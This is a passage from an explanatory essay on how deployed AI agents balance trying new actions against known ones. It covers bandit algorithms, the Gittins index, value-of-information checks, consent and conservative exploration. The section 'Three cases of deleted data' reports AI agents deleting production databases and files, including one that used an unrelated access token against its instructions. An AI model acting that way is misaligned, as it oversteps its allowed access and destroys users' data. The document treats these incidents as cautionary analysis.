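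Schulz and colleagues compared people's choices of positions along a line with those of an algorithm that explores within a safety limit. The algorithm treats a position as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its reward is above the limit. It then identifies which safe positions might give the highest reward and which might show that more positions are safe. People favoured positions that were safe or might pay best, but they chose positions that could expand the safe area less often than otherwise expected. In a second experiment, on a grid of 121 squares, they slightly favoured squares that could expand the safe area.

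This caution didn't necessarily lower their scores. In the second experiment, people scored higher in rounds with a limit than in rounds without one. Without the limit, they explored more of the grid, and their scores did not improve significantly over the ten choices. The extra exploration might have helped in a longer round.

People seemed to respond more to having a limit than to how high it was. In the first experiment, the share of positions below the red line ranged from 55% to 80% across groups, but the groups scored similarly and stayed similarly close to positions they had already tried. With only about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a person who reacts the same way to any limit will sometimes be too timid. Schulz and colleagues note a similar result in another task, where people earn money by inflating a balloon on a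 screen, lose it if the balloon bursts, and typically stop too soon.

### A bad first result and a disaster that hasn't happened yet

People stop using an option after a bad result, so they get no further results that could correct the impression. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. An undeserved good impression doesn't last in the same way, because people keep using the option and find out what it is really like.

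Take the operations agent's new repair, and suppose an engineer is making the choices instead. The default repair works 70% of the time, and the engineer abandons the new one as soon as its record drops below that. If the new repair really works 80% of the time, a failure in any of the first three trials is enough to end its use. The chance of this is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.49

So about half the engineers following this rule would reject the better repair within three trials and never find out that it was better. But if the new repair works only 60% of the time and succeeds in its first three trials, the engineer keeps using it and its success rate soon falls. Denrell and March showed with models of learning that this asymmetry creates a bias against options that are new or have variable results, even in learners who don't dislike risk.

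Small samples can also make an option look too good. Suppose each use of another repair saves an engineer an hour, but one use in 100 corrupts the sales records, which take 200 hours to fix. On average, the repair wastes an hour per use. Yet there is an 82% chance that the engineer will see only savings in the first 20 uses. The engineer would need about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one corruption.

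Hertwig, Erev and colleagues, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), compared people who read a description of the odds with people who had to discover them by sampling. Those who sampled chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, partly because many had drawn small samples with few or no rare events, and partly because they gave more weight to recent results. If a loss occurs 10% of the time, someone who considers only the last three results has a 73% chance of seeing no loss among them.

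People sometimes take more risks just after a rare loss. Feher da Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Plonsky and colleagues in which one option gave a gain 90% of the time and a loss 10% of the time, while the other always gave nothing. After a loss, people chose the risky option more often than usual for several trials, then less often. They may have believed that another loss was unlikely to come so soon, although the trials were independent.

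### What carries over to agents

The experiments with lights and shapes give no reason to build probability matching into an agent. If the operations agent suspects that corrupt files are more common at the end of the month, it can look for that pattern in its records while it keeps using the repair most likely to work. If an engineer finds the true cause of every crash the next morning, the agent learns how common each cause is without having to choose the less promising repair.

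The students' response to the number of choices left is more useful. Thompson sampling has no such adjustment, and a designer could add one without copying the students' tendency to explore too much.

The amount of risk people accept in these games is a poor guide to how much a deployed agent should take. Volunteers who explore badly lose a few cents or the rest of a round, and they bear that loss themselves. A deployed agent's mistakes affect other people, for example by delaying their sales reports or deleting their records.

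The hot stove effect does carry over to AI agents, because it depends on which results the learner gets to see. An agent that only exploits can drop a good repair after one failure, just as an engineer can. Thompson sampling reduces the problem, and testing on cloned data reduces it further. Rare disasters are harder to deal with, because even an agent with a perfect memory can't tell from 20 successful repairs whether any of the next 100 will corrupt data. If it relies on trials to find out, it has to corrupt some data first.

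## When is information worth the mistakes it takes to get?

A trial can pay for itself if its result improves enough later decisions. Suppose the agent tries an alternative a set number of times and then keeps whichever action proved better. The trials are worthwhile if

chance that the alternative is better × gain per use × number of later uses

comes to more than the number of trials times the expected cost of each one.

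Take a second kind of failure that the operations agent handles, jobs that crash because someone has renamed a column in the source data. The default repair works 90% of the time. A new repair works out the column's new name from its contents. There is a 20% chance that it works 95% of the time and an 80% chance that it works only 80% of the time, so its expected success rate is

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.83

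Each trial loses 0.07 successes on average, so 50 trials lose 3.5. Suppose those 50 trials show for certain whether the repair is better than the default. If it is, the agent switches and gains 0.05 successes per job. If not, the agent goes back to the default. With a 20% chance that the repair is better, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 successes per later use, and the agent breaks even after 350 later uses. The break-even point depends heavily on that initial chance. If it is 10% instead, the agent needs 850 later uses.

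The repair might also have a 0.1% chance per trial of picking the wrong column and overwriting sales figures, a loss as bad as 1,000 failed jobs. That would add one expected failure to every trial. The expected loss from 50 trials would then equal 53.5 failed jobs, and breaking even would take 5,350 later uses. The agent's own log would usually contain no sign of this danger, since there is a 95% chance that no such loss happens in 50 trials.

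The figure of 5,350 also depends on engineers removing the danger before the agent adopts the repair permanently. If every later use carried the same risk, the new repair would lose an average of one success per use and gain at most 0.05, so no horizon would be long enough to justify trying it.

### Wrong conclusions and early stopping

Fifty trials can't show for certain whether the new repair is better. Given the starting odds, the agent should switch only if the new repair succeeds at least 46 times out of 50. With this rule, it rejects a better repair about 10% of the time and adopts a worse one about 2% of the time. These errors reduce the value of the information from 0.01 to about 0.0075 successes per later use.

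But the agent doesn't have to finish all 50 trials. The fifth failure already rules out 46 successes, so the agent can stop there and reach the same decision. A bad repair reaches its fifth failure after about 25 trials, and the whole plan then loses an average of 1.5 successes instead of 3.5.

| Plan | Later uses needed to break even | With the 0.1% risk per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trials that settle the question | 350 | 5,350 |
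| 50 trials, allowing for wrong conclusions | 470 | 7,150 |
| The same, but stopping at the fifth failure | 200 | 4,170 |

Too few trials can be worse than none. Even after 12 successes in a row, the new repair's expected success rate is 89.9%, slightly below the default's. An agent that plans to run 12 trials and then decide will therefore return to the default whatever the results, so it loses 0.84 successes on average for information that cannot change its decision.

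### Putting a price on an uncertain action

It would be better to decide after every result whether another trial is worthwhile. Gittins and Jones published a way to do this in 1974. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe it as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. An action's Gittins index is the guaranteed reward that the agent would value the same as trying the action with the freedom to abandon it later.

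Their introductory example has three boxes, of which the agent may keep one. An open box contains 10. Opening either of the others costs 1. Box 1 holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, while box 2 holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. On average, after the cost of opening, they are worth only 6 and 2.6, which makes stopping at 10 look sensible. But the agent can still take the 10 if a box turns out to be empty. The index G of a box is the fallback at which opening it would just break even:

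- box 1: ½ × (14 − G) = 1, so G = 12
- box 2: ⅕ × (18 − G) = 1, so G = 13

Both are above 10, so the agent should open a box, starting with box 2, the long shot. Opening box 1 only if box 2 is empty earns 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the opposite order.

For repeated choices, the index needs a discount factor, a number below 1 by which each later reward counts for less than the one before. With a factor of 0.99, the hundredth success from now counts for about 37% as much as one today. This factor can naturally be read as a 1% chance after each job that the system is gone and the lesson is useless. *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) notes that a discount factor d acts like a horizon proportional to 1/(1 − d), which here means about 100 decisions. When the default has a known payoff, the rule in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017)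 is to experiment if the index is above that payoff and to use the default otherwise.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, tabulate the index for actions that succeed or fail, starting from a uniform prior. They also give a version for a fixed number of remaining decisions, the Whittle index. Their values apply directly to the batch repair for memory failures, whose default worked 70% of the time:

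| Record of the batch repair | Discount factor 0.99 | 80 jobs left | 40 jobs left | 1 job left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0.870 | 0.856 | 0.811 | 0.500 |
| One failure | 0.7005 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.333 |
| Two failures | 0.567 | 0.546 | 0.488 | 0.250 |
| One success, one failure | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0.724 | 0.500 |

With the discount factor of 0.99, the agent tries the batch repair immediately. After one failure, a second try is just barely worthwhile, and after two failures the agent abandons the repair. With 80 jobs left, it gives up after one failure, and on the last job it doesn't try the repair. If the default worked 90% of the time, the batch repair's initial index of 0.870 would be too low to justify even one try.

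The gap between an action's index and its expected success rate is the value of learning, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) states that when two actions have the same expected payoff, the less familiar one is more desirable. A less familiar action can even outrank one with a higher expected success rate. In Villar and colleagues' table, an action with an expected rate of 40% based on little evidence has an index of 0.673, while a better-known action with an expected rate of 50% has an index of 0.650.

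Unlike Thompson sampling, the Gittins index also accounts for the size of a loss. The earlier action has a 10% chance of always gaining 1 and a 90% chance of always losing 100. Under the Gittins rule, the agent tries it only if the effective horizon is longer than 900 decisions.

The rule maximises expected discounted reward, but it can miss the best action. If a batch repair whose true success rate is 80% fails its first two trials, the agent never returns to it, whereas Thompson sampling probably would. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that an action doesn't change while the agent isn't using it. A trial that deletes files another repair needs breaks that assumption.

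### One user or a thousand copies

If a user asks an agent to fix one renamed column and will never need such a repair again, a trial loses 0.07 successes on average and gains nothing. A user with one such failure a month would need 29 years to reach 350 later uses. A thousand copies of the agent, each meeting one such failure a week and sharing what they learn, would reach 350 in two and a half days and 5,350 in under six weeks.

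Sharing lessons between copies of an agent changes the discount factor in the same way. If a lesson has a 1% chance of going out of date each week, an agent with one relevant job a week has an effective horizon of 100 decisions. A hundred copies with a shared memory, each with one such job a week, have an effective horizon of about 10,000 decisions.

Carmakers already work on this scale. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Tesla trains new models on data from cars it has sold, then updates the navigation of all its vehicles together. But if 50 misleading trials lead a fleet to adopt the worse column repair, every copy will then average one fewer success per ten jobs. Hundreds of copies may also try the repair before the first result comes back, so someone has to set a single limit on the total number of trials across the fleet.

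An agent should also check a shared record before running any new trial. In *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built research agents that first consult a library of lessons from earlier experiments and run a small pilot only if the library can't settle the choice. This improved results on research benchmarks and reduced interaction with the model. The concern there was saving computation, but the same order suits an agent whose trials can harm users.

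### Learning without deliberate trials

A greedy agent, which always chooses the action that looks best, can sometimes still learn about every action. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies agents that see facts about each user or job, called the context, before they choose. Suppose batches look like the better repair for large jobs and a bigger machine looks better for small ones. A greedy agent then keeps collecting evidence on both repairs without giving any job the one that looks worse for it.

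For two actions, they prove that the greedy agent's regret grows only logarithmically, the best possible rate, if its users or jobs are varied enough. The proof assumes that contexts arrive independently from a fixed distribution and that each action's expected reward is a weighted sum of the facts in the context, or a standard transformation of one. Write the context as a vector X, and let u be the difference between the agent's estimated weights for the two actions, so that the agent picks the first action when Xᵀu is positive. The condition, which they call covariate diversity, is that for every possible u the smallest eigenvalue of

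E[X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is above some fixed positive number. (The 1{…} counts only the contexts in which the first action looks at least as good.) In other words, however wrong the current estimates are, each action must still look best in a steady share of cases, and those cases must differ from one another in every respect that affects the reward.

This condition is demanding. It fails whenever an action can look worse in every case, as a new repair can if the agent uses a single success rate for all jobs. It also fails if the model includes a constant for each repair's general quality, because a low enough constant outweighs the details of any particular job. Without enough diversity, or with three or more actions, the greedy agent still has some chance of learning the best policy, but if it settles on a worse one, its losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

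Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and begins to explore only if a test shows that its estimates are improving too slowly. At that point, people can also drop the neglected action instead of risking mistakes to learn about it.

The greedy method does better in practice than the conditions suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. An agent with very varied work may need few deliberate trials, as long as someone notices when it stops using an action altogether.

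### Who pays for the lesson

Today's user bears the error and later users get the benefit, but all these calculations add up gains and losses as if they fell on one person. If one user supplies all 50 trials of the column repair, that user needs 350 later uses to break even. If 50 users supply one trial each, each is 0.07 successes down and makes that up in seven later uses. Spreading trials out is therefore fairer as well as less noticeable. It helps much less with the version that has the 0.1% risk, because one user in a thousand would still lose the equivalent of 1,000 jobs, which a slightly better repair would never make up for.

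A medical study from the 1980s shows how hard this decision can be when the stakes are high. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, or ECMO, uses a modified heart-lung machine to oxygenate a patient's blood outside the body. Doctors at the University of Michigan had seen it save newborns with failing lungs whom they had expected to die. They felt obliged to run a randomised study, but were reluctant to withhold the machine from half the babies.

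In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) describe their compromise, an adaptive rule called randomised play-the-winner. It works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. A randomly drawn ball decides the next baby's treatment and is then put back. The urn gains another ball for that treatment if the baby survives, or one for the other treatment if the baby dies.

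The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, which made the odds 3 to 1 that the next draw would choose ECMO. After that, the draw never chose conventional treatment. Such a run was plausible, since the chance that the next eight draws all choose ECMO is 3/11, or 27%, if every baby on it survives. In the end, 11 babies received ECMO and all lived to leave hospital, while only one received conventional treatment. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls.

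The rule spared babies the treatment that seemed worse, but it left the study with almost no evidence about that treatment. Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, explains why colleagues in Boston were not convinced. The only baby on conventional treatment was also the sickest in the study, and nobody knew how well the others would have done without ECMO. Ware's group ran a second study that assigned treatments evenly until four babies had died in one group, then gave all later babies the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. Of the next 20 babies, all on ECMO, 19 survived.

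Conventional treatment did better in the second study than anyone expected, given that 11 of 13 comparable babies at the Boston hospitals had died on it in 1982 and 1983. The study therefore found something important, but the statistician Donald Berry replied that the evidence for ECMO was already ample and that assigning babies to anything else was unethical. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) still called the value of ECMO controversial. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* reports a later pooling of four studies, in which 77% of babies survived with ECMO and 44% without.

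Evidence too weak to persuade the people who must act on it can lead to more experiments, and more harm, later on. Villar and colleagues simulated studies of 148 patients, with one treatment that worked 30% of the time and another that worked 50% of the time. Splitting patients evenly between the treatments cured 59 on average and had an 81% chance of detecting the difference. The Gittins rule cured 70, but had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. A form of Thompson sampling cured 65 and had an 80% chance. An agent that only has to choose its own next repair can work with weak evidence about the worse option, but a company that wants to justify a change to its customers may need stronger evidence.

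### Exploring without consent

Unusually, both groups assigned the treatment first and asked parents for consent only if the baby was to have ECMO. Bartlett and colleagues wanted to spare distraught families a confusing choice, and the guilt of having picked the "wrong" treatment if the baby died. But the parents of babies on conventional treatment did not learn about the study. Ware defended the method but admitted that this raised difficult questions.

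Still, a review board had approved a written protocol for those studies. A deployed agent that explores picks its own experiments, perhaps thousands a day. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, argue that this raises questions that ordinary experiments on users did not, and that some common safeguards don't work well on such systems. They consider the questions urgent because such systems are used in areas like transport and healthcare.

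There is a reasonable case for not asking users first. When the worst result is a late report, the question may bother the user more than the failure would. The default can also be the more harmful choice, as conventional treatment seems to have been for those babies. Users also benefit from trials that earlier users went through. And volunteers may differ from other users. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2022) discusses replacing platform experiments, which critics fault for a lack of meaningful consent, with studies of users who choose a setting for themselves. If mostly expert users switch on a new repair, its record will be a poor guide to how it works for beginners.

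One objection to exploring is that users expect an agent to do the job they give it as well as it can, and an agent that picks a worse-looking repair for the sake of other customers isn't doing that. The user may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that tonight's report goes to the auditors. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* examines another concern, that exploration may place too much of the burden on particular people or groups.

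Part of the objection can be met by making exploration acceptable for each user individually. In *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2020), the agent may choose at random between actions only if that user's expected outcome, given everything the agent knows, is at least as good as under a known safe action. Some earlier methods got users to explore by relying on them not knowing what the system had already seen, which Bahar and colleagues regard as manipulation.

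Under this rule the agent can't try the column repair at all if the 90% default is its only other option, since any mix would average less than 90%. But suppose it has already found a repair that works 92% of the time. It can then give the untested repair, at 83%, to up to 22% of jobs:

0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.83 ≈ 0.90

Fifty trials would take about 225 jobs. Users would give up part of an improvement, but nobody's expected result would fall below the default's. Bahar and colleagues show that the order of trials also matters. The agent needs actions that look good at the outset to offset the risk of testing those that look bad. If it tries the good ones alone and they disappoint, it can no longer test the others. Their model is simpler than most deployments because it assumes that one trial permanently reveals an action's reward and that the agent's prior is correct.

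The guarantee also holds only on average, before the random choice is made. It would allow the version of the repair with the 0.1% risk on just under 2% of jobs, and the low odds would not help a user whose sales figures disappeared. For small, repeatable mistakes, a general notice, a way to opt out and a limit on how many trials any one user bears seem enough. For anything much worse, the agent should have explicit consent. Even explicit consent may not cover everyone affected, because the engineer who approves a risky repair cannot consent for the customers whose payments it delays.

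## When should an agent check before it acts?

On average, each trial of the risky column repair loses as much value as 1.07 successful jobs add, mostly because of the small chance that it overwrites sales figures. The agent could instead run the repair on a copy of the file and compare the sales total with yesterday's, or ask the engineer whether it has found the right column. Either check would take minutes and let the agent learn about the repair without putting data at risk.

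Language-model agents can often choose a check over a trial, because their tools also let them read files, query databases, run tests and ask questions. A check can also help sooner than a trial, by improving the very next action, so it can be worthwhile even on the last job. In the earlier example of a crash with 20 equally likely causes, reading the log raises the chance of picking the right repair from 1 in 20 to 100%.

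### The price of a check

As before, a successful job scores 1 and a failed one 0. Let p be the agent's chance of success if it acts now, and q its chance if it checks first. The check takes time, which multiplies the final reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. Acting now is worth p on average and checking first is worth γ × q, so the agent should check when

γ × q > p

Suppose 70% of crashes come from a lack of memory and 30% from a corrupt file. Without a check, the agent's best choice is the memory repair, so p is 0.70. Suppose also that the agent can always find the cause in the log, and that reading it leaves a 98% chance that the sales report still comes out on time. Checking is then worth 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which is more than 0.70, so the agent should read the log.

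Now suppose the log is missing. A scan of every input file would also reveal the cause, but it is so slow that the report would miss its deadline 40% of the time. Checking is now worth only 0.60, so the agent should apply the memory repair at once.

Many checks leave some uncertainty. If the log shows the cause of 80% of crashes and leaves the odds at 70 to 30 for the rest, then q, the chance of being right after the check, is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.94. Checks can also lose their value when overused. An engineer who gets 40 approval requests a night may start approving them unread. Then q is no higher than p, the chance of being right without the check, and each request only causes delay.

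So far a wrong repair has cost nothing beyond the failed job. Suppose it also does damage worth L successful jobs, for instance by overwriting a file. Acting now is then worth

p − (1 − p) × L

and checking first is worth

γ × q − (1 − q) × L

The damage is not multiplied by γ because a late mistake destroys as much as a prompt one. In the slow scan example, the two choices are equally good when the damage is worth a third of a job, and the agent should run the scan if the damage is any greater.

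If the check always gives the right answer, q is 1, and acting without it is better only when p is above (γ + L)/(1 + L). The threshold rises quickly with the damage:

| Damage from a wrong action | Certainty needed to skip the slow scan (γ = 0.60) | Certainty needed to skip the log (γ = 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 1 job | 80% | 99% |
| 10 jobs | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 jobs | 99.6% | 99.98% |
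| 1,000 jobs | 99.96% | 99.998% |

When a mistake would be very harmful, the drawbacks of checking hardly matter. Even a scan that ruins 40% of reports is worth running unless the agent is almost certain that it is right.

The agent may also be able to do nothing, which scores 0. Suppose the damage would cancel the value of 100 jobs and the scan gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. Acting now is worth −29.3, and scanning first is worth 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.01 × 100, or about −0.41. Both are below 0, so the agent should leave the job for the engineer.

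### Can language models weigh the cost?

To use the rule, an agent must be able to estimate the chances of success and compare them with the drawbacks of a check. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested these two abilities separately. Its method gives the model explicit probabilities and lets it decide. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three tasks.

The simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The model can open a box to see whether the prize is there, which multiplies the final reward by γ, or end the game by guessing. With two boxes, opening either one reveals where the prize is, so the model should guess when the more likely box has a probability above γ of holding the prize.

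With three boxes that shortcut can fail, because opening one may leave the question unsettled. Suppose the boxes are equally likely and γ is 0.4. Guessing now is worth 1/3, or 0.333. If the model opens a box, it finds the prize a third of the time. Otherwise two boxes remain, and guessing between them is worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 it would get by opening another. So opening a box first is worth

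0.4 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.267

and the model should guess at once, even though its chance of being right is below γ. The general method, which Ding and colleagues give in an appendix, compares guessing the likeliest box with opening it, and works out the value of the remaining boxes in the same way. An agent with several possible repairs faces the same problem if each test can rule out only one cause.

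Over 100 games, the model followed the optimal strategy 94% of the time when it was given each box's probability of being the right one, and 23% of the time when it wasn't. With the probabilities but no reasoning before it answered, it followed the optimal strategy in only 20% of games. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2. The reasoning model calculated that guessing the 68% box was worth 0.68 and opening it first was worth 0.192, so it guessed. Without reasoning, the model opened the 4% box, then the 68% box, and then guessed the last one, when a correct guess was worth only 0.04.

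The jump from 23% to 94% shows that even a small model can handle the comparison once it has good numbers, so the harder problem is getting those numbers. The lower score doesn't mean the model was reasoning badly, since nobody can reliably find the best strategy without knowing the odds.

In the second task, the model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could look up a document before answering. Looking up a document raised accuracy from 23% to 58%, but multiplied the reward by a γ between 0.1 and 0.65. With this discount, always looking up a document earned slightly less than never doing so (0.213 against 0.226).

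Deciding whether a lookup is worthwhile requires an estimate of how likely the model is to be right without it, and the model's own estimates were very poor. Ding and colleagues found that its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, was 0.618, where 0 is perfect. They cut the error to 0.029 by fitting a curve that converts each stated confidence into the model's accuracy at that level on other questions.

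An error of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose γ is 0.6, which makes looking up a document worth 0.6 × 0.58, or about 0.35. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 85% will answer from memory, but if its true chance is 23%, it should look up the document.

In the third task, the model had to write code to read a data file without knowing the file's format. It could test for the column separator, the quotation mark or the number of header lines to skip, or it could run its code and see what happened. The file's name gave hints about the format, which a small separate program turned into probabilities. Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for running the code from half to four times the penalty for a test.

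When the model wasn't given the probabilities, it always ran at least one test before its first attempt, whatever the penalties. Further training by reinforcement learning, with tasks scored by reward after penalties, raised its reward, but it still always tested first. When given the probabilities, the model adjusted to the penalties and sometimes ran the code before testing.

| Task | Average reward without probabilities | Average reward with probabilities |
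|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.476 | 0.625 |
| Factual questions | 0.283 | 0.293 |
| Data files, no extra training | 0.229 | 0.240 |
| Data files, after reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 0.268 |

The gains on the more realistic tasks were only 3% to 5%. For the trained agents reading data files, the advantage was statistically clear only when running the code reduced the reward no more than a test did. None of the tasks included a penalty for damage. A wrong attempt at reading a file loses a little reward, so always testing first is slightly wasteful there, but it would usually be a good habit for an agent that might overwrite the file.

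When Ding and colleagues gave the trained agent probabilities that put 95% on wrong formats, it earned a reward of 0.203, compared with 0.259 when it had no probabilities. It earned 0.251 with probabilities that treated every format as equally likely. An operations agent would therefore do better to treat the safety of a repair as unknown than to rely on a confident guess.

### Stopping when the agent can't be sure

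An agent in doubt can also stop, without calculating anything. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions to quit make agents safer. They gave 12 models (one counted twice, with and without extended reasoning) 144 tasks in ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate banks, smart locks, medical records and other systems. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important.

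In one example, a user asks the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent with ordinary instructions sent the money to the first. Another, told only that it was allowed to quit, noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. A third was told to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, and it stopped and asked which address to use. Answering would take the user a few seconds and could prevent the loss of the whole balance.

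Another language model scored every run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission to quit alone raised safety by 0.17 on average. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Among the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Some of the open-weight models hardly responded to the detailed instructions; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, never quit.

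The safety gain is partly automatic, because an agent that takes no risky action gets the top safety score. The small loss of helpfulness is more informative, because it suggests that the agents mostly quit tasks they would otherwise have handled badly. But the simulator was set up to make failures likely. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the detailed instructions, and it would be useless for routine repairs if it quit those as often. GPT-5 quit only 12% and still gained 0.33 in safety, from a much higher starting point, so more capable models may not have to quit as many tasks.

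Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting a coarse mechanism and suggest that agents should learn to choose between asking for clarification, seeking permission and stopping. Their detailed instructions are a step in this direction, since they tell the agent not to quit if it can first gather more information through safe actions, or if some other action is definitely safe. Following these instructions, the operations agent would read the log before giving up on a job.

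### Three cases of deleted data

On 24 April 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, gives the fullest account of the damage in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups stored with it were gone.

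The agent had not confirmed that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. In the explanation it wrote afterwards, which Crane quotes, it listed checks it had skipped, such as finding out whether other environments used the volume, reading Railway's documentation and asking first. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but these checks were available.

Looking up the volume might have taken a minute. The outage lasted at least 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, so on time alone the lookup was worthwhile if the chance of a mistake was above 1 in 1,800. Even waiting an hour for Crane to answer a question would have been worthwhile if the chance was above 1 in 30. Even lower chances would have justified checking, because an hour of outage did far more harm than an hour of an agent's waiting. Customers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses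 had no record of who they were.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the rest of the data two days after the deletion, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). The agent had instructions against destructive actions, and Crane concludes that instructions can't be the only safeguard. Bonagiri and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since their instructions made unsafe actions less common but didn't eliminate them. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself.

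Railway made mistakes easier to undo instead. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that people who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect at once. Railway now allows 48 hours for both. An undo period reduces L in the rule, provided that somebody notices the mistake in time, so the agent needs less certainty before it acts.

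The second case, from September 2026, comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent was repairing software that analyses stock-options data and had to rebuild a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, that environment contained junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live project. The deletion also made the project's version history unrecoverable. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the error to a script the agent had written.

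The agent did not know whether everything that appeared to be inside the test folder was really stored there. It could have checked by searching the folder for junctions or by doing a dry run that counted the files to be deleted. Either would probably have taken seconds or minutes. A copy of the project on another machine would have limited the damage even without either check.

But the agent may have had no doubts to prompt a check. In other cases from 2026, an agent also seems to have mistaken something valuable for something disposable. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how the agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

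An agent that checks only when its own estimate of p is low will miss mistakes like these. Requiring a check before every bulk deletion is safer, however confident the agent is. The check should establish what the data is, where it is stored and what else uses it. These checks add little time because bulk deletions are a small share of an agent's work. If the operations agent makes ten bulk deletions a week and each check takes a minute, the checks take under nine hours a year.

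The third case may not involve an AI error. In October 2026, the finished edit of a season of the Swedish version of *The Challenge*, a reality competition, disappeared weeks before its premiere. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) also reports TV4's denial.

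The backup system had failed too, regardless of who or what deleted the edit, so the producers had to recut the season from the surviving raw footage. They could have tried restoring one episode from the backup before giving any person or agent permission to delete files on that server. The test would have taken perhaps an hour or two, compared with months of editing.

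## Can an agent explore without falling far below its current performance?

A check of the logs may show why a job crashed, but the agent can learn how often a new repair works on real jobs only by trying it on some of them. The company may accept those trials as long as the total losses stay within what it can tolerate. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) states this condition mathematically. Its example is a company that wants to try new content on its website but can never let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level, because it needs the cash to operate. An ordinary bandit algorithm might more than make up for its early losses within five years, but the company could run out of money first.

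### A budget for trials

The company chooses α, the fraction of its usual reward that it is willing to lose. If μ₀ is the average reward of the default action, the conservative constraint is that after every decision t

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

The left side is the expected total from the actions the agent has taken, and the right side is the set fraction of what the default would have earned. The agent's budget is the left side minus the right side, and it must never be negative.

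Suppose μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each decision raises the right side by 0.45. A default action raises the left side by 0.5, so it adds 0.05 to the budget. An unknown action might earn nothing, so it may use up 0.45. The agent starts with an empty budget, so it needs nine default actions before it can try one unknown action.

The number of default actions per trial is (1 − α)/α, which depends only on α because both amounts are proportional to μ₀. This gives 9 default actions per trial for an allowance of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

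### Conservative UCB, step by step

The agent doesn't know the true averages, so it has to estimate its budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, adds a safety test to an upper-confidence-bound rule. At each decision the agent

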